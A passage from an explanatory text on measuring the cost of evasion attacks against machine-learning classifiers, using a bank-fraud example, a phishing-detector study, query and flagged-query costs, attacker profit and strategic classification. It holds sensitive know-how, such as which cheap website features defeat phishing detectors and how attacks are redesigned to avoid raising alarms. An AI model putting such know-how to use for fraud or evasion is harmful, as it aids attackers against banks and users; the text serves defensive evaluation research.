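If the bank blocked all disguises with a card, the area would rise to 0.629, while the average over successes would fall from $7.80 to $0.30. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) treats failures in a similar way when it counts an attack's queries to a classifier. It first averages over successes only, then repeats the calculation with every failure counted as 10,000 queries, the maximum.

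The area depends on the maximum budget, which the evaluator has to choose. With a maximum of $100 instead of $30, the bank's original area would be 0.447. Scionis and colleagues avoid this choice when they compare attacks on an image classifier by stopping at the distance where the strongest combination of attacks has fooled the classifier on every picture. The bank's curve never reaches zero, so it offers no such stopping point. The area also gives every budget between zero and the maximum the same weight. A bank that believes fraudsters will spend around $10 learns more from S($10), which is 62.5 percent.

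### A study of phishing detectors

Allagan and colleagues used these measures to test whether a more accurate phishing detector is also harder to evade. Their dataset has 30 features for each of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of which are phishing sites. Each feature has the value suspicious, neutral or legitimate. They trained four types of model on three quarters of the sites: logistic regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost, another version of boosted trees. They then compared the models on the same 300 phishing sites, drawn from those of the 1,225 in the test set that all four models detected.

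Their attacker is only allowed to make features look less suspicious. The true minimal costs may be lower, but not higher, because an attacker could also use other tricks, such as adding harmless content to the page. On their cost scale, one unit stands for a change that the operator can make within a day, and four units for changes that take several weeks.

| Type of feature | Suspicious to neutral | Suspicious to legitimate | Suspicious to legitimate, strict prices |
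|---|---|---|---|
| Superficial, such as links, forms and the security certificate | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Domain registration period and listing by Google | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Infrastructure, such as web traffic and the age of the domain | 4 | 8 | impossible |

The strict prices represent an attacker who has no time to build a convincing history. They also rule out moving an infrastructure feature from neutral to legitimate. Uniform-cost search then found the cheapest way past each detector, up to a maximum of 18 units, with a median running time of 0.3 seconds per site. With all 30 features and the ordinary prices, the results were:

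| Model | Accuracy | Median minimal cost | Lower and upper quartile | Changes made to the three most altered features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7% | 2 | 1 and 2 | 96% |
| Random forest | 95.0% | 2 | 2 and 3 | 84% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3% | 2 | 2 and 2 | 89% |
| XGBoost | 96.5% | 2 | 2 and 3 | 82% |

The most accurate model made less than half as many errors as the least accurate one, but the median cost of evading it was the same. Changing one superficial feature from suspicious to legitimate has a cost of 2 units. Against the boosted trees, attackers most often changed the page's links, its security certificate and the address its forms send data to. With a budget of 4 units, attackers could disguise at least 97 percent of sites from each model for which the study gives survival figures.

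The random forest and XGBoost were slightly harder to evade than logistic regression, though. At least a quarter of the sites could be disguised at a cost of only 1 unit against logistic regression, while at least a quarter required 3 or more against the other two models. The median does not show this difference because costs are whole numbers and most attacks fall between 1 and 3 units.

### Sites that became impossible to disguise

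Allagan and colleagues also trained the models on eight features, mostly about infrastructure, which lowered accuracy to between 86.9 and 90.4 percent. The next table shows how these smaller models performed under both sets of prices. The median covers only the sites the search found a disguise for.

| Model with eight features | No disguise within 18 units, ordinary prices | No disguise within 18 units, strict prices | Median cost, both price lists | Normalised area, ordinary to strict |
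|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0.081 to 0.086 |
| Random forest | 0% | 18% | 2 | 0.104 to 0.247 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0% | 17% | 2 | 0.091 to 0.231 |
| XGBoost | 0% | 19% | 2 | 0.096 to 0.251 |

Under strict costs, attackers could not disguise 17 to 19 percent of sites against the three models that combine many trees, yet the median cost did not change. Including those sites at infinite cost would not have changed it either, because attackers could still disguise well over half of all sites for 2 units or less. Only the survival curve and the area under it show the improvement. The curve levels off at about 18 percent instead of falling to zero, and the area more than doubles because each blocked site contributes the full 18 units.

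The eight features still included a superficial one, the security certificate, and almost every lowest-cost attack began by changing it. If a site's certificate was suspicious or neutral, the attacker could improve it and evade the classifier at a cost of 1 or 2 units. If the certificate already looked legitimate, the attacker could not do this, and the strict costs ruled out many of the alternatives. Logistic regression did not improve because attackers could find other low-cost changes. With all 30 features, the strict costs did not make any site impossible to disguise against any model. The improvement therefore required a small set of features, a suitable type of model and an attacker with little time.

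The published areas are probably too low. For the boosted trees with all 30 features, the lower quartile is 2 units, so at least three quarters of the sites cost 2 or more, and the rest cost at least 1. The average cost across all sites is therefore at least 1.75 units, and the normalised area at least 1.75/18 = 0.097, but Allagan and colleagues report 0.076. The areas can still show that strict prices helped the tree models if the same error affects all of them, but their absolute values are unreliable.

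### Is there a floor under the cost?

Allagan and colleagues explain the equal medians with a proposition about cheap changes. Let c_min be the lowest price of any single change, and suppose that for a share α of the eligible inputs, one change at this price is enough to get past the classifier. Then

Pr[MEC(x) ≤ c_min | F(x) = y] ≥ α,

and if α is at least 1/2, the median minimal evasion cost is at most c_min.

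For each of these inputs, the change with cost c_min is a successful attack. MEC(x) is the lowest cost among the successful attacks on x, so it is at most c_min. These inputs make up a share α of the total, which proves the inequality. If α is at least one half, then at least half of the MEC values are at most c_min, and so is the median.

The proposition is correct but explains less of the data than Allagan and colleagues suggest. The lowest price was 1 unit, and with all 30 features only 31 percent of sites needed just one change at that price. This is less than half, so the proposition does not limit the median, which was 2. It does apply to a set of seven superficial features, for which the share was 62 percent and the median was 1.

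The proposition also doesn't rule out a better classifier, because α depends on the classifier. A model that ignored all superficial features would have an α of zero at a price of 1 unit, though it would probably be less accurate. Allagan and colleagues acknowledge that the size of α must be measured. They found that four common types of model, trained in the ordinary way, all relied on features that are cheap to change. Another type of model, or one trained to resist attacks, might not.

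Their tests with altered prices support the view that a few cheap changes determine the result. The median rose in proportion to the price of superficial changes and did not change when the other prices did. When superficial changes cost four times as much, the three most frequently altered features still accounted for 82 percent of all changes made to get past the boosted trees, compared with 89 percent at the original prices.

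Raising a price and blocking a change affect the bank's figures differently. Suppose a new email domain cost $5 instead of $0.20, and every successful disguise still needed one. All 480 disguises would cost $4.80 more, raising the average from $7.80 to $12.60. With a budget of $30, the success rate would remain at 60 percent. Blocking every disguise that uses a card would lower both the success rate and the average cost.

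## Counting queries, computing time and failed attempts

The average cost of successful attacks covers the changes but not the search for them. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed a median of 23 changes to disguise a message from naive Bayes, but a median of 261,000 queries to find them. A query is an input that the attacker submits to the classifier to see its output. An attacker may also use computing time and make attempts that fail.

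Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, separated the cost of the search from the cost of the change. If Q is the number of queries and C the budget for changes, their attacker tries to

minimise Q, subject to F(x') ≠ F(x) and c(x, x') ≤ C.

In spam filtering, for example, each query means sending an email and possibly losing an account. In one test, a proposed attack needed about 16 queries to get past a neural network, whereas random search needed more than 400. Both had the same budget of 10 units for changes, so a report that left out the number of queries would omit the main difference between them.

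An attacker can often shorten the search by accepting a more expensive disguise. Kireev and colleagues compared their greedy search with an exhaustive one that always finds the cheapest disguise. The greedy search's disguises cost 1.8 times the minimum on average. At least half cost the minimum, but a few cost over 100 times as much.

### Queries, seconds and dollars

The number of queries matters when the classifier's owner charges for them, limits them or watches for unusual ones. It matters much less to an attacker who has the classifier on their own hardware. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, mentions a model locked inside a secure chip, which the attacker can query without limit but cannot read.

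When a service charges per query, the query count can be used to calculate the price of an attack. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) cites an image-recognition service that charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries, so an attack with a million queries would cost $2,400. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), which attacks AI models that interpret images, 121 queries per image cost between $0.15 and $0.21, depending on the model. Sending the same queries to a model on the researchers' own computers incurred no fees.

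Computing time is rarely a serious obstacle for an attacker who needs only one disguised input. Kireev and colleagues' attacks call the classifier thousands of times, but this can take only seconds per input. The time is a greater burden for a defender training a classifier on thousands of disguised inputs, and Kireev and colleagues had to develop a faster approximation for this. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, likewise concludes that attackers often have a computational advantage over defenders.

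*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found diminishing returns from using more computation to examine more candidate changes at each step of an attack. To compare attacks fairly, the *SoK* survey recommends giving them equal running time instead of an equal number of steps, because an attack with quick steps can take more of them in the same time and may succeed more often.

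Kireev and colleagues combine success and speed by dividing the success rate by the running time. A faster attack can score higher on this ratio even if it succeeds less often. On the TwitterBot data with a budget of $10,000, their own search succeeded 85.35 percent of the time and a simpler search 85.04 percent, but the simpler search had a slightly better ratio. The difference in success rate is tiny here, but a very fast attack could have an excellent ratio and still fail on most inputs.

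An evaluation should therefore report the cost of changes, the number of queries and the running time in separate columns. Adding them up requires a price for each query and each hour of computing, and these prices vary between attackers. An evaluator who knows these prices can add a total in dollars and keep the original columns, so that readers with other prices can recalculate it.

### Queries that raise an alarm

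Even queries to the same classifier can have very different costs. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a platform hardly notices an ordinary holiday photo, but may slow down or suspend an account that uploads a picture its filter flags as harmful. They define the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

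where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Since outsiders rarely know these costs, they recommend reporting both counts.

In tests of existing attacks on an image classifier, they found that between 50 and 84 percent of the queries would have been flagged. Attacks that made fewer queries in total also had fewer flagged, so counting only flagged queries would not have changed the ranking. The ranking did change once they redesigned the attacks to avoid flags. The table compares an existing attack with its redesigned version, both run against a commercial filter for explicit images at the same median size of change.

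| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 225 | 172 | 25 |
| Redesigned | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The last column assumes that the attacker loses an account after seven flagged uploads, a figure based on Meta's published rules. The redesigned attack makes 86 more queries than the original but has 93 fewer flagged, so its total cost is lower whenever c_flagged is more than 86/93 (about 0.92) of c₀.

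The choice is less clear for attacks that keep the L₂ distance small. Redesigning an old attack reduced its flagged queries from 4,975 to 686, fewer than the 953 of the best existing attack. But the redesigned attack made about 1.7 million queries in total, compared with 1,752 for the existing one. By the formula, the redesigned attack costs less only if c_flagged is more than roughly 6,000 times c₀. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from the rules of Facebook and Twitter that this ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so either attack could cost less.

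Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that the redesigned attacks treat ordinary queries as free. One of them makes about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. If a platform suspends an account after 10 violations and allows 2,400 posts a day, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. The ordinary queries require about 400 if the attacker opens a new account each time the daily limit is reached. An attacker who instead waited for the limit to reset could send the million queries from ten accounts in about six weeks.

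Salmani and colleagues adapted several attacks to any ratio between the cost of a flagged query and that of an ordinary one. The benefit depends on the ratio. When a flagged query cost twice as much, their version of one attack reduced the median distance only from 2.24 to 2.13 for the same total cost. When a flagged query cost 1,000 times as much, the distance fell from 23.72 to 12.28.

A fixed cost per flagged query may still be too simple. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that an attacker's probing looks so unlike normal use that simple monitoring could stop existing attacks before they succeed, in which case the attacker could not continue by paying for more queries. Debenedetti and colleagues also suggest measuring a defence by the number of flagged queries an attacker makes before succeeding, since a detector that raises 500 alarms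 in that time gives its owner more chances to react than one that raises five.

### Choosing easy targets

The average number of queries per input is a suitable measure only if the attacker has to attack every input. Suya, Evans and Tian (2018), in *Adversaries Don’t Care About Averages*, studied an attacker who needs a certain number of successes and can choose which inputs to attack. They ran two attacks on 500 pictures of cats, trying to make a classifier label them as ships. ZOO used an average of 32,590 queries per picture, and AutoZOOM, a more efficient version, used 4,263. The medians were lower because a small share of difficult pictures took many of the queries.

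AutoZOOM failed on about 180 pictures, using the maximum of 10,000 queries on each. These failures account for about 1.8 million of its 2.13 million queries. The roughly 320 successes took about 1,000 queries each, a quarter of the published average.

Suya, Evans and Tian then let the attacker start with the cat pictures that the classifier already considered most likely to be ships. To obtain 50 successes with AutoZOOM, this attacker needed 3.7 percent of the queries that an attacker choosing pictures at random needed. An attacker who knew in advance which pictures were easiest would have needed about a third fewer queries than the one who used the classifier's scores.

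The follow-up *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) found similar variation on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The easiest tenth of the pictures took 1,522 queries each on average, compared with 14,828 for all of them. Against a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist attacks, choosing which pictures to attack by the classifier's scores reduced the queries needed for 10 successes from 25,005 to 1,070. Scoring the 1,000 candidate pictures probably took about 1,000 of those 1,070 queries.

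However, the attacker must be able to recognise easy inputs. When *Hybrid Batch Attacks* tried the same method on ImageNet with 100 candidates, the first success took 32,490 queries on average, more than the 22,178 for random choice. The method did save queries when the attacker wanted five or ten successes. When the attacker started from pictures that already fooled their own models, the first success took only 28 queries.

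The same applies to money. A fraudster who can choose among all 800 flagged payments but needs only 100 to get through can pick from the 300 that cost $0.30 each to disguise. The average of $7.80 is 26 times what this fraudster would spend per payment, although the cheapest payments to disguise may not be the most valuable. An evaluator can report the average for the easiest 10 percent beside the overall average. The overall average is still useful for an attacker who cannot choose, and the cost of the particular input matters most to someone like a loan applicant, who has only one application to disguise.

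### The cost of failures

When failed attempts cost money, the average over successes no longer shows what the attacker pays for each success. Suppose an attacker makes n attempts, k of which succeed, and spends T in total. The success rate is k/n and the mean spending per attempt is T/n, so

cost per success = T/k = (T/n)/(k/n) = mean spending per attempt / success rate.

The bank's fraudster spends $3,744 on the 480 successful disguises. If each of the 320 failures cost $20.30, they would add $6,496, bringing the total to $10,240. The mean cost per attempt would then be $10,240/800 = $12.80, and the cost per success would be $12.80/0.6 = $21.33. The average over successes alone would still be $7.80.

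The same formula works for queries. AutoZOOM made 2.13 million queries and had about 320 successes, which is about 6,700 queries per success, counting the queries from failed attempts.

Separating successes from failures shows why a low success rate is expensive:

cost per success = average cost of a success + average cost of a failure × (1 − ASR)/ASR.

The last fraction is the number of failures per success. At a success rate of 60 percent there are two failures for every three successes, but at 10 percent there are nine failures for every success. If the average costs of successful and failed attempts stayed the same, the cost per success would rise to $7.80 + 9 × $20.30 = $190.50.

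Cost per success also avoids a problem with the average, which falls misleadingly from $7.80 to $0.30 when the bank blocks the 180 disguises that need a card. If the fraudster still paid $20.30 for each of those attempts, the same $10,240 would buy only 300 successes, and the cost per success would rise from $21.33 to $34.13.

### Testing before paying

A fraudster who tests first, as in the setting of Kireev and colleagues, never pays for a failed disguise. The cost per success is then the average over successes, $7.80, plus the cost of testing. Suppose testing took 2,000 queries for each of the 800 payments, at $2.40 per 1,000 queries. Testing would cost $3,840, including the queries spent on the 320 failures. This adds $8.00 per success, raising the cost per success to $15.80.

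Such testing requires a way to query the detector without consequences. The search stops at the first payment that passes, so the detector would flag nearly all its queries. If each query were a real payment, the bank would probably block the card long before the search ended.

Sometimes an attacker cannot test an attack on the target classifier at all. The *SoK* survey gives the example of malware that has to get past a victim's scanner that the attacker cannot access. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly notes that network intrusion detection systems are not designed for outsiders to query.

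An attacker without access to the target model can test on a substitute, but an altered input that fools the substitute may fail against the target. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, only 3.4 percent of the ImageNet pictures made with the attacker's own models also fooled the target in the intended way. At that rate, an attacker who paid for each attempt would pay for about 28 failures for every success.

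The next table shows what the bank's fraudster would pay with and without testing. It leaves out the cost of queries and assumes that a disguise that works without a new card also works with one.

| What the fraudster does | Total spending | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first and pays only for disguises that work | $3,744 | 480 | $7.80 |
| Knows which payments need a card, but pays $20.30 for each failure | $10,240 | 480 | $21.33 |
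| Buys the full $20.30 disguise for every payment | $16,240 | 480 | $33.83 |
| Uses only the $0.30 disguise for every payment | $240 | 300 | $0.80 |

Without testing, using the $0.30 disguise on every payment is by far the cheapest method per success, but it gets 180 fewer payments through than buying a new card for each of the 800 payments. The new cards would cost $16,000 more, or about $89 for each additional success.

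## Measuring the attacker's utility

A fraudster who pays $20.30 to disguise a payment makes a good profit if the payment is worth $200 and a loss if it is worth $15. The success rate and the average cost are the same in both cases, so an evaluator also needs to know what the attacker receives. Kireev and colleagues call this the gain, g, and define the utility of an altered input x' as the gain minus the cost of the change:

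u(x') = g(x') − c(x, x').

The attacker deploys an altered input only if it gets past the classifier and its utility is at least τ, a margin of zero or more. With τ = 0, the attacker is willing to break even. A larger margin might cover the attacker's time or the work of writing the attack software, neither of which is part of c.

If the attacker cannot change the gain, then g(x') = g(x) for every altered version of x, and the condition u ≥ τ becomes a limit on the cost:

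g(x) − c(x, x') ≥ τ, and therefore c(x, x') ≤ g(x) − τ = ε(x).

Each input now has its own budget ε(x). A fraudster who requires a margin of $50 will spend up to $10 disguising a $60 payment and up to $150 disguising a $200 payment, so only the larger payment justifies buying a new card. If the gain is below the margin, the budget is negative and the attacker leaves the input unchanged.

### Three attacker goals

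An attacker might accept any evasion within a fixed budget, accept any evasion that makes enough profit, or look for the most profitable evasion within a budget. The table applies these goals to two payments. The first is worth $15 and has one working disguise, which costs $20.30. The second is worth $200 and has two working disguises, which cost $0.30 and $20.30.

| Goal | $15 payment | $200 payment |
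|---|---|---|
| Any evasion for at most $30 | disguises it and loses $5.30 | accepts either disguise |
| Any evasion with a profit of at least $50 | leaves it alone | accepts either disguise |
| Maximum profit, spending at most $30 | leaves it alone | uses the $0.30 disguise |

An attacker with a fixed budget can lose money on small payments and miss large ones. With a limit of $10, for example, neither the first nor the third attacker would spend $20.30 to get a $2,000 payment through. When the gain is constant, the most profitable disguise is also the cheapest, so the third attacker seeks the lowest evasion cost. Kireev and colleagues tested this goal in preliminary experiments and found only marginal differences from the cost-bounded attack.

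The first two goals can lead to similar or very different results, depending on the data. On the IEEE-CIS card transactions, the greedy attack succeeded 56.6 percent of the time with a budget of $30 and 56.2 percent when the attacker only had to break even. Nearly every transaction that a fraudster could disguise was therefore worth more than the disguise cost. On TwitterBot, the attack succeeded 80.2 percent of the time with a budget of $1,000, but only 21.6 percent when it had to break even.

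The TwitterBot figure is hard to interpret because the gain is the account's follower count, while the costs are in dollars. Subtracting one from the other treats each follower as worth $1. If a follower were worth ten cents, even fewer attacks would be profitable.

### Average, total and per-attempt profit

Kireev and colleagues average utility over successful attacks on eligible inputs, just as they average cost:

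average utility = E[u(A(x)) | F(A(x)) ≠ y and F(x) = y].

Suppose that the bank's 300 payments with a $0.30 disguise are worth $60 each, and the 180 with a $20.30 disguise are worth $200 each. The fraudster earns $59.70 on each of the first group and $179.70 on each of the second. The average utility is

(300 × $59.70 + 180 × $179.70) / 480 = $50,256 / 480 = $104.70.

The average utility of a successful attack is $104.70, which is the average gain of $112.50 minus the average cost of $7.80. The same data give two other figures, which depend on whether the fraudster pays for failed attempts.

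| Figure | Failures cost nothing | Each of the 320 failures costs $20.30 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility per success | $104.70 | $104.70 | How much does a working disguise earn? |
| Total profit | $50,256 | $43,760 | Is the whole campaign worth starting? |
| Profit per attempted input | $62.82 | $54.70 | Is it worth trying another payment before knowing whether the attack will work? |

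A fraudster who paid $45,000 for attack software would make money if failed attacks were free and lose money if they cost $20.30 each. The average utility per success would be $104.70 in both cases, because it excludes the costs of the software and the failed attacks.

The profit per attempted input combines the success rate with the average utility:

profit per attempt = ASR × average utility − (1 − ASR) × average cost of a failure.

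For the bank, this is 0.6 × $104.70 − 0.4 × $20.30 = $54.70. It assumes that the next payment resembles the 800 already tried.

Average utility has the same selection problem as average cost. If the fraudster raised the margin to $100, the $60 payments would no longer be worth attacking. The average utility would rise from $104.70 to $179.70, but the success rate would fall from 60 to 22.5 percent and the total profit from $50,256 to $32,346. A bank that saw only the average might think the threat had grown.

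A fraudster who cannot test for free also has to use some attempts to learn what works. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) presents an attack on card-fraud detectors that uses reinforcement learning, a method of learning from rewards, to balance trying new payments against repeating ones that already get through. For such an attacker, total profit is more informative than the average profit per success, because it includes the attempts used for learning.

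Success rates alone are a poor measure of the money at stake. *FRAUDability* (2023), a study of bank fraud, reports the amount stolen alongside the attack's injection rate and the time until detection. In two of its experiments the injection rate was about 96 percent, but the attacker stole about €2,880 in one and €3,690 in the other. Many evaluations still leave money out. *FraudBench*, for example, counts the feasible records that change a model's prediction, and lists budgets based on money and profit as future work.

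### Profits against undefended models

Kireev and colleagues measured the utility of cost-bounded attacks on undefended models. On IEEE-CIS, the average was between about $10 and $125 per attack, depending on the model, and was highest for TabNet. On the HomeCredit loan applications, the average was between $400,000 and $600,000.

The HomeCredit figures are so high because the gain is the whole loan amount. This is reasonable for an applicant who plans to take the money and disappear, but not for one who exaggerates their income and intends to repay. The second applicant gains only the use of the money, and pays interest for it. Even when a borrower defaults, the lender may have received some repayments or be able to seize property.

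The gain is also much larger than the other terms in the calculation. The largest fixed budget in the HomeCredit attacks was $10,000, at most 2.5 percent of the average profit, so the average utility is almost the same as the average loan among the successful attacks. If the true gain were 10 percent lower, the utility would fall by at least $40,000, four times the largest budget. An error of that size in the gain could change the reported utility more than a defence that made every disguise ten times more expensive.

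Large gains also lead to implausible budgets. An applicant for a $500,000 loan who only needs to break even could spend $500,000 on the application, enough for 50 of the $10,000 operations that raise a credit score. Few people who need a loan have that much money. An evaluator can avoid this by applying both limits,

c(x, x') ≤ min(ε, g(x) − τ),

where ε is the money the attacker has available. The attacker then never spends more than they own or more than the attack is worth to them.

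The gains on IEEE-CIS are more plausible, but using the full transaction amount probably still overstates them. A fraudster who buys goods with a stolen card usually has to resell them at a discount. If the bank's fraudster gets 30 percent of the purchase price, the gains fall from $60 and $200 to $18 and $60, and the average utility falls from $104.70 to $25.95. If resale brought in less than about 10 percent, the disguises that need a new card would lose money. The bank may not know the resale price, but it can judge whether it is likely to be below that level.

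The results for utility-bounded attacks do not fit the definition of average utility. If the margin is $500,000, every success earns at least $500,000, so the average over successes cannot be lower. Kireev and colleagues list margins of up to $800,000 for HomeCredit but report average utilities of only $200,000 to $400,000. Some attacks probably succeeded at the higher margins, since cost-bounded attacks on one of the models earned about $600,000 on average. Kireev and colleagues may have counted failures as zero, which would make these figures average profits per attempted input.

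If the averages for the cost-bounded attacks also include failed attempts, the range from $10 to $125 partly reflects differences in the success rate. An attack that earned $125 per success but worked only 8 percent of the time would earn $10 per attempt. For TabNet, the averages per attempt and per success are close because nearly every attack succeeded.

### When the attacker can change the gain

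A fraudster can often choose the size of a payment. The gain then depends on the altered input, and the limit on the cost becomes

c(x, x') ≤ g(x') − τ.

The evaluator can no longer compute one budget per payment in advance and has to check the utility of each altered version.

Kireev and colleagues tested this on IEEE-CIS by letting the attacker change the transaction amount, with each $1 increase costing $1. The success rate and utility of attacks on undefended models did not differ substantially from those in the constant-gain experiment.

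Their price for raising the amount explains part of this result. If the fraudster increases a payment by d dollars, the gain and the cost both rise by d, so the utility is

(g(x) + d) − (c + d) = g(x) − c,

where c is the cost of the other changes. For example, raising a $60 payment to $200 with a $0.30 disguise leaves the profit at $59.70. A larger amount helps only if it makes the payment look less suspicious. Lowering the amount reduces the gain, so it too is worthwhile only if it helps the payment pass.

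This price would suit someone who pays the extra money themselves, but a fraudster with a stolen card spends someone else's money. If the increase were free, the same change would raise the profit from $59.70 to $199.70. The fraudster would then raise every payment until the detector flagged it or the card reached its limit. The experiment suggests varying the amount does little to help payments evade the detector, but it does not show how much a fraudster could earn by making larger purchases at no extra cost.

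The choice of price also affects the two types of attacker differently. Under these prices, an attacker with a fixed $30 budget could not raise a payment by $500, because the increase alone would exceed the budget, but a utility-bounded attacker could, because the larger gain would cover the cost.

### The risk of getting caught

A payment that passes the detector may still lead to an investigation later. Kireev and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected loss from the gain. If p is the probability of getting caught and L is what the attacker loses in that case, the utility becomes

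u = g − c − p × L.

L should include everything the attacker would lose, such as a fine and any gain they would have to give back. The probability p should cover only discovery after the payment has passed, since the success rate already accounts for payments the detector flags.

Suppose getting caught costs the bank's fraudster $1,000 and happens after 2 percent of successful payments. The expected loss is then $20 per payment, and the average utility falls from $104.70 to $84.70. At 6 percent, the expected loss is $60, so each $60 payment loses $0.30 on average, while each $200 payment still earns $119.70. A higher risk of detection therefore discourages small frauds before large ones.

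The probability p can also depend on the disguise. If several changes look more suspicious together than separately, the evaluator can give that disguise a higher p to account for the added risk, which the sum of the prices leaves out.

The evaluator still has to estimate p and L. Kireev and colleagues suggest estimating p from public statistics, but these may not describe a new kind of attack. The formula also treats a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $100, but someone facing prison may not. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) argues that models should represent human behaviour more realistically, instead of assuming that people simply maximise a payoff minus a cost.

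### The defender's loss

The attacker's gain can differ from the defender's loss. Suppose the fraudster resells the goods from the 480 successful payments for 30 percent of their price and makes $12,456 in profit. If the bank refunds the customers in full and spends $15 handling each case, it loses $54,000 + $7,200 = $61,200, almost five times as much. The bank needs to know the fraudster's profit to predict which attacks are worthwhile for fraudsters, and its own loss to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

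*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) weights errors by the harm to the defender, using a cost matrix with one entry for each pair of classes. The entry C(j, k) is the harm done when an attacker makes an input from class j look like class k. Here "cost" means the defender's harm, whereas c(x, x') is the attacker's expense.

One method trains classifiers with mathematical guarantees that no change within a fixed distance can cause particular errors. For each input, it adds up the costs of the errors that the guarantee does not rule out. The robust cost is the average of these sums over all inputs from classes with at least one costly error. A lower robust cost means stronger guarantees against costly errors.

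In one experiment, loosely based on cheque forgery, the attacker wants a handwritten digit to look like a larger one. The harm is the square of the difference between the two digits, so turning a 1 into a 2 has a harm of 1 and turning it into a 9 has a harm of 64. A model trained with a cost matrix of these values had a robust cost of 0.947, compared with 2.245 for a model trained to resist all errors equally. The error rate on unaltered digits rose slightly, from 3.39 to 3.47 percent.

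The robust cost can overstate the harm. If the guarantee does not rule out the classifier reading a 3 as a 5 or as an 8, the robust cost adds the costs of both errors, 4 + 25 = 29, although the forger can cause only one of them at a time. A missing guarantee also does not mean that an attack exists.

Kireev and colleagues call this work a notable exception to the usual assumption that all adversarial examples matter equally. But the matrix assigns harm to pairs of classes, so every fraudulent payment that passes as honest counts as equally harmful, whether it is worth $20 or $2,000. For a detector with two classes and an attacker who modifies only fraudulent payments, the robust cost is a constant times the share of fraudulent payments without a guarantee. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) later gave another way to obtain such guarantees, also with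 costs for pairs of classes.

*Group-based Robustness* (Lin, Lucas and colleagues, 2023) counts only the errors that serve the attacker's goal. To make cars brake suddenly, for instance, an attacker might alter a speed-limit sign so that a car reads it as a stop sign or a much lower limit. Any of these errors would make the car brake, but most others would not.

Their method also covers goals that require several successes at once. In one example, burglars can open a bank vault only by impersonating three different employees to a face-recognition system, so two successful impersonations are worth nothing. Average utility is a poor measure of this attack because it assigns a separate gain to each altered input.

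An attacker can also design the attack to cause as much harm as possible. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack, 2019) divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs into 900 ordinary and 100 sensitive ones. Mistaking a sensitive class for an ordinary one has a cost of 200, and other errors have costs between 1 and 5. The paper's attack is designed to make the classifier so uncertain that even its safest answer has a high expected cost. The table shows the results for a model that had already been trained to resist attacks and always chose the most probable class.

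| Attack | Accuracy | Average cost | Increase over unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 6.47 | |
| Aims for a random wrong class | 57.0% | 8.44 | 1.97 |
| Aims for a costly wrong class | 56.9% | 8.45 | 1.98 |
| Raises the expected cost | 60.1% | 13.94 | 7.47 |

The attack on expected cost caused the fewest errors but by far the most harm, so ranking the three attacks by success rate would have put the most harmful one last. When the defender chose the answer with the lowest expected cost instead of the most probable one, the average cost under the same attack fell from 13.94 to 3.50, but accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell, from 68.3 to 61.2 percent.

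Hartnett and colleagues analyse the contest between attacker and defender as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. This is a reasonable model of a saboteur who only wants to cause damage, but not of a thief who resells goods at a discount and so gains less than the victim loses. It also leaves out what the attacker spends.

### Strategic classification

Research on strategic classification studies people who change their features at a cost to get a favourable decision, often without breaking any rules. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their home, because this number correlates with success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with cheap books that nobody reads.

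Hardt and colleagues describe a game with two players. The first, called Jury, publishes a classifier. The second, called Contestant, sees the classifier and may change the input before Jury classifies it. The classifier's answer f(x') is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and Contestant's payoff is

f(x') − c(x, x').

Contestant gains 1 − (−1) = 2 when a rejected input becomes accepted, so it changes a rejected input only if acceptance costs less than 2. Because the gain is the same for every input, this utility-bounded attack is equivalent to a cost-bounded attack with one fixed budget. The average utility of the successes is 2 minus their average cost, so reporting both gives no more information than reporting one.

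Later work often keeps the gain fixed. In *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025), acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, and people change their features if this costs less than 1. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) lets the value of the outcome vary from person to person. According to Kireev and colleagues, it is the only earlier work in this field with gains other than 1 and −1, but it focuses on what linear classifiers can learn from examples and does not provide practical attacks.

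The cost can also depend on the classifier. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies students who adapt to an admission rule. In its experiment, giving a feature less weight in the rule raises the cost of manipulating it. A cost function that the evaluator fixes in advance would not capture this effect.

Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Most of the features were technically easy to change, so the costs of changing them mainly represented lost revenue. For example, removing a web address from a spam message is easy but may make the message useless to the spammer.

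An evaluator who reports utility can instead subtract the lost revenue from the gain. If removing the address reduces a message's value from $10 to $6, the evaluator can use a gain of $10 and a cost of $4, or a gain of $6 and no cost. The utility is $6 either way, but the average cost differs, so the evaluator should state which method they used. Doing both would count the $4 twice and wrongly reduce the utility to $2.

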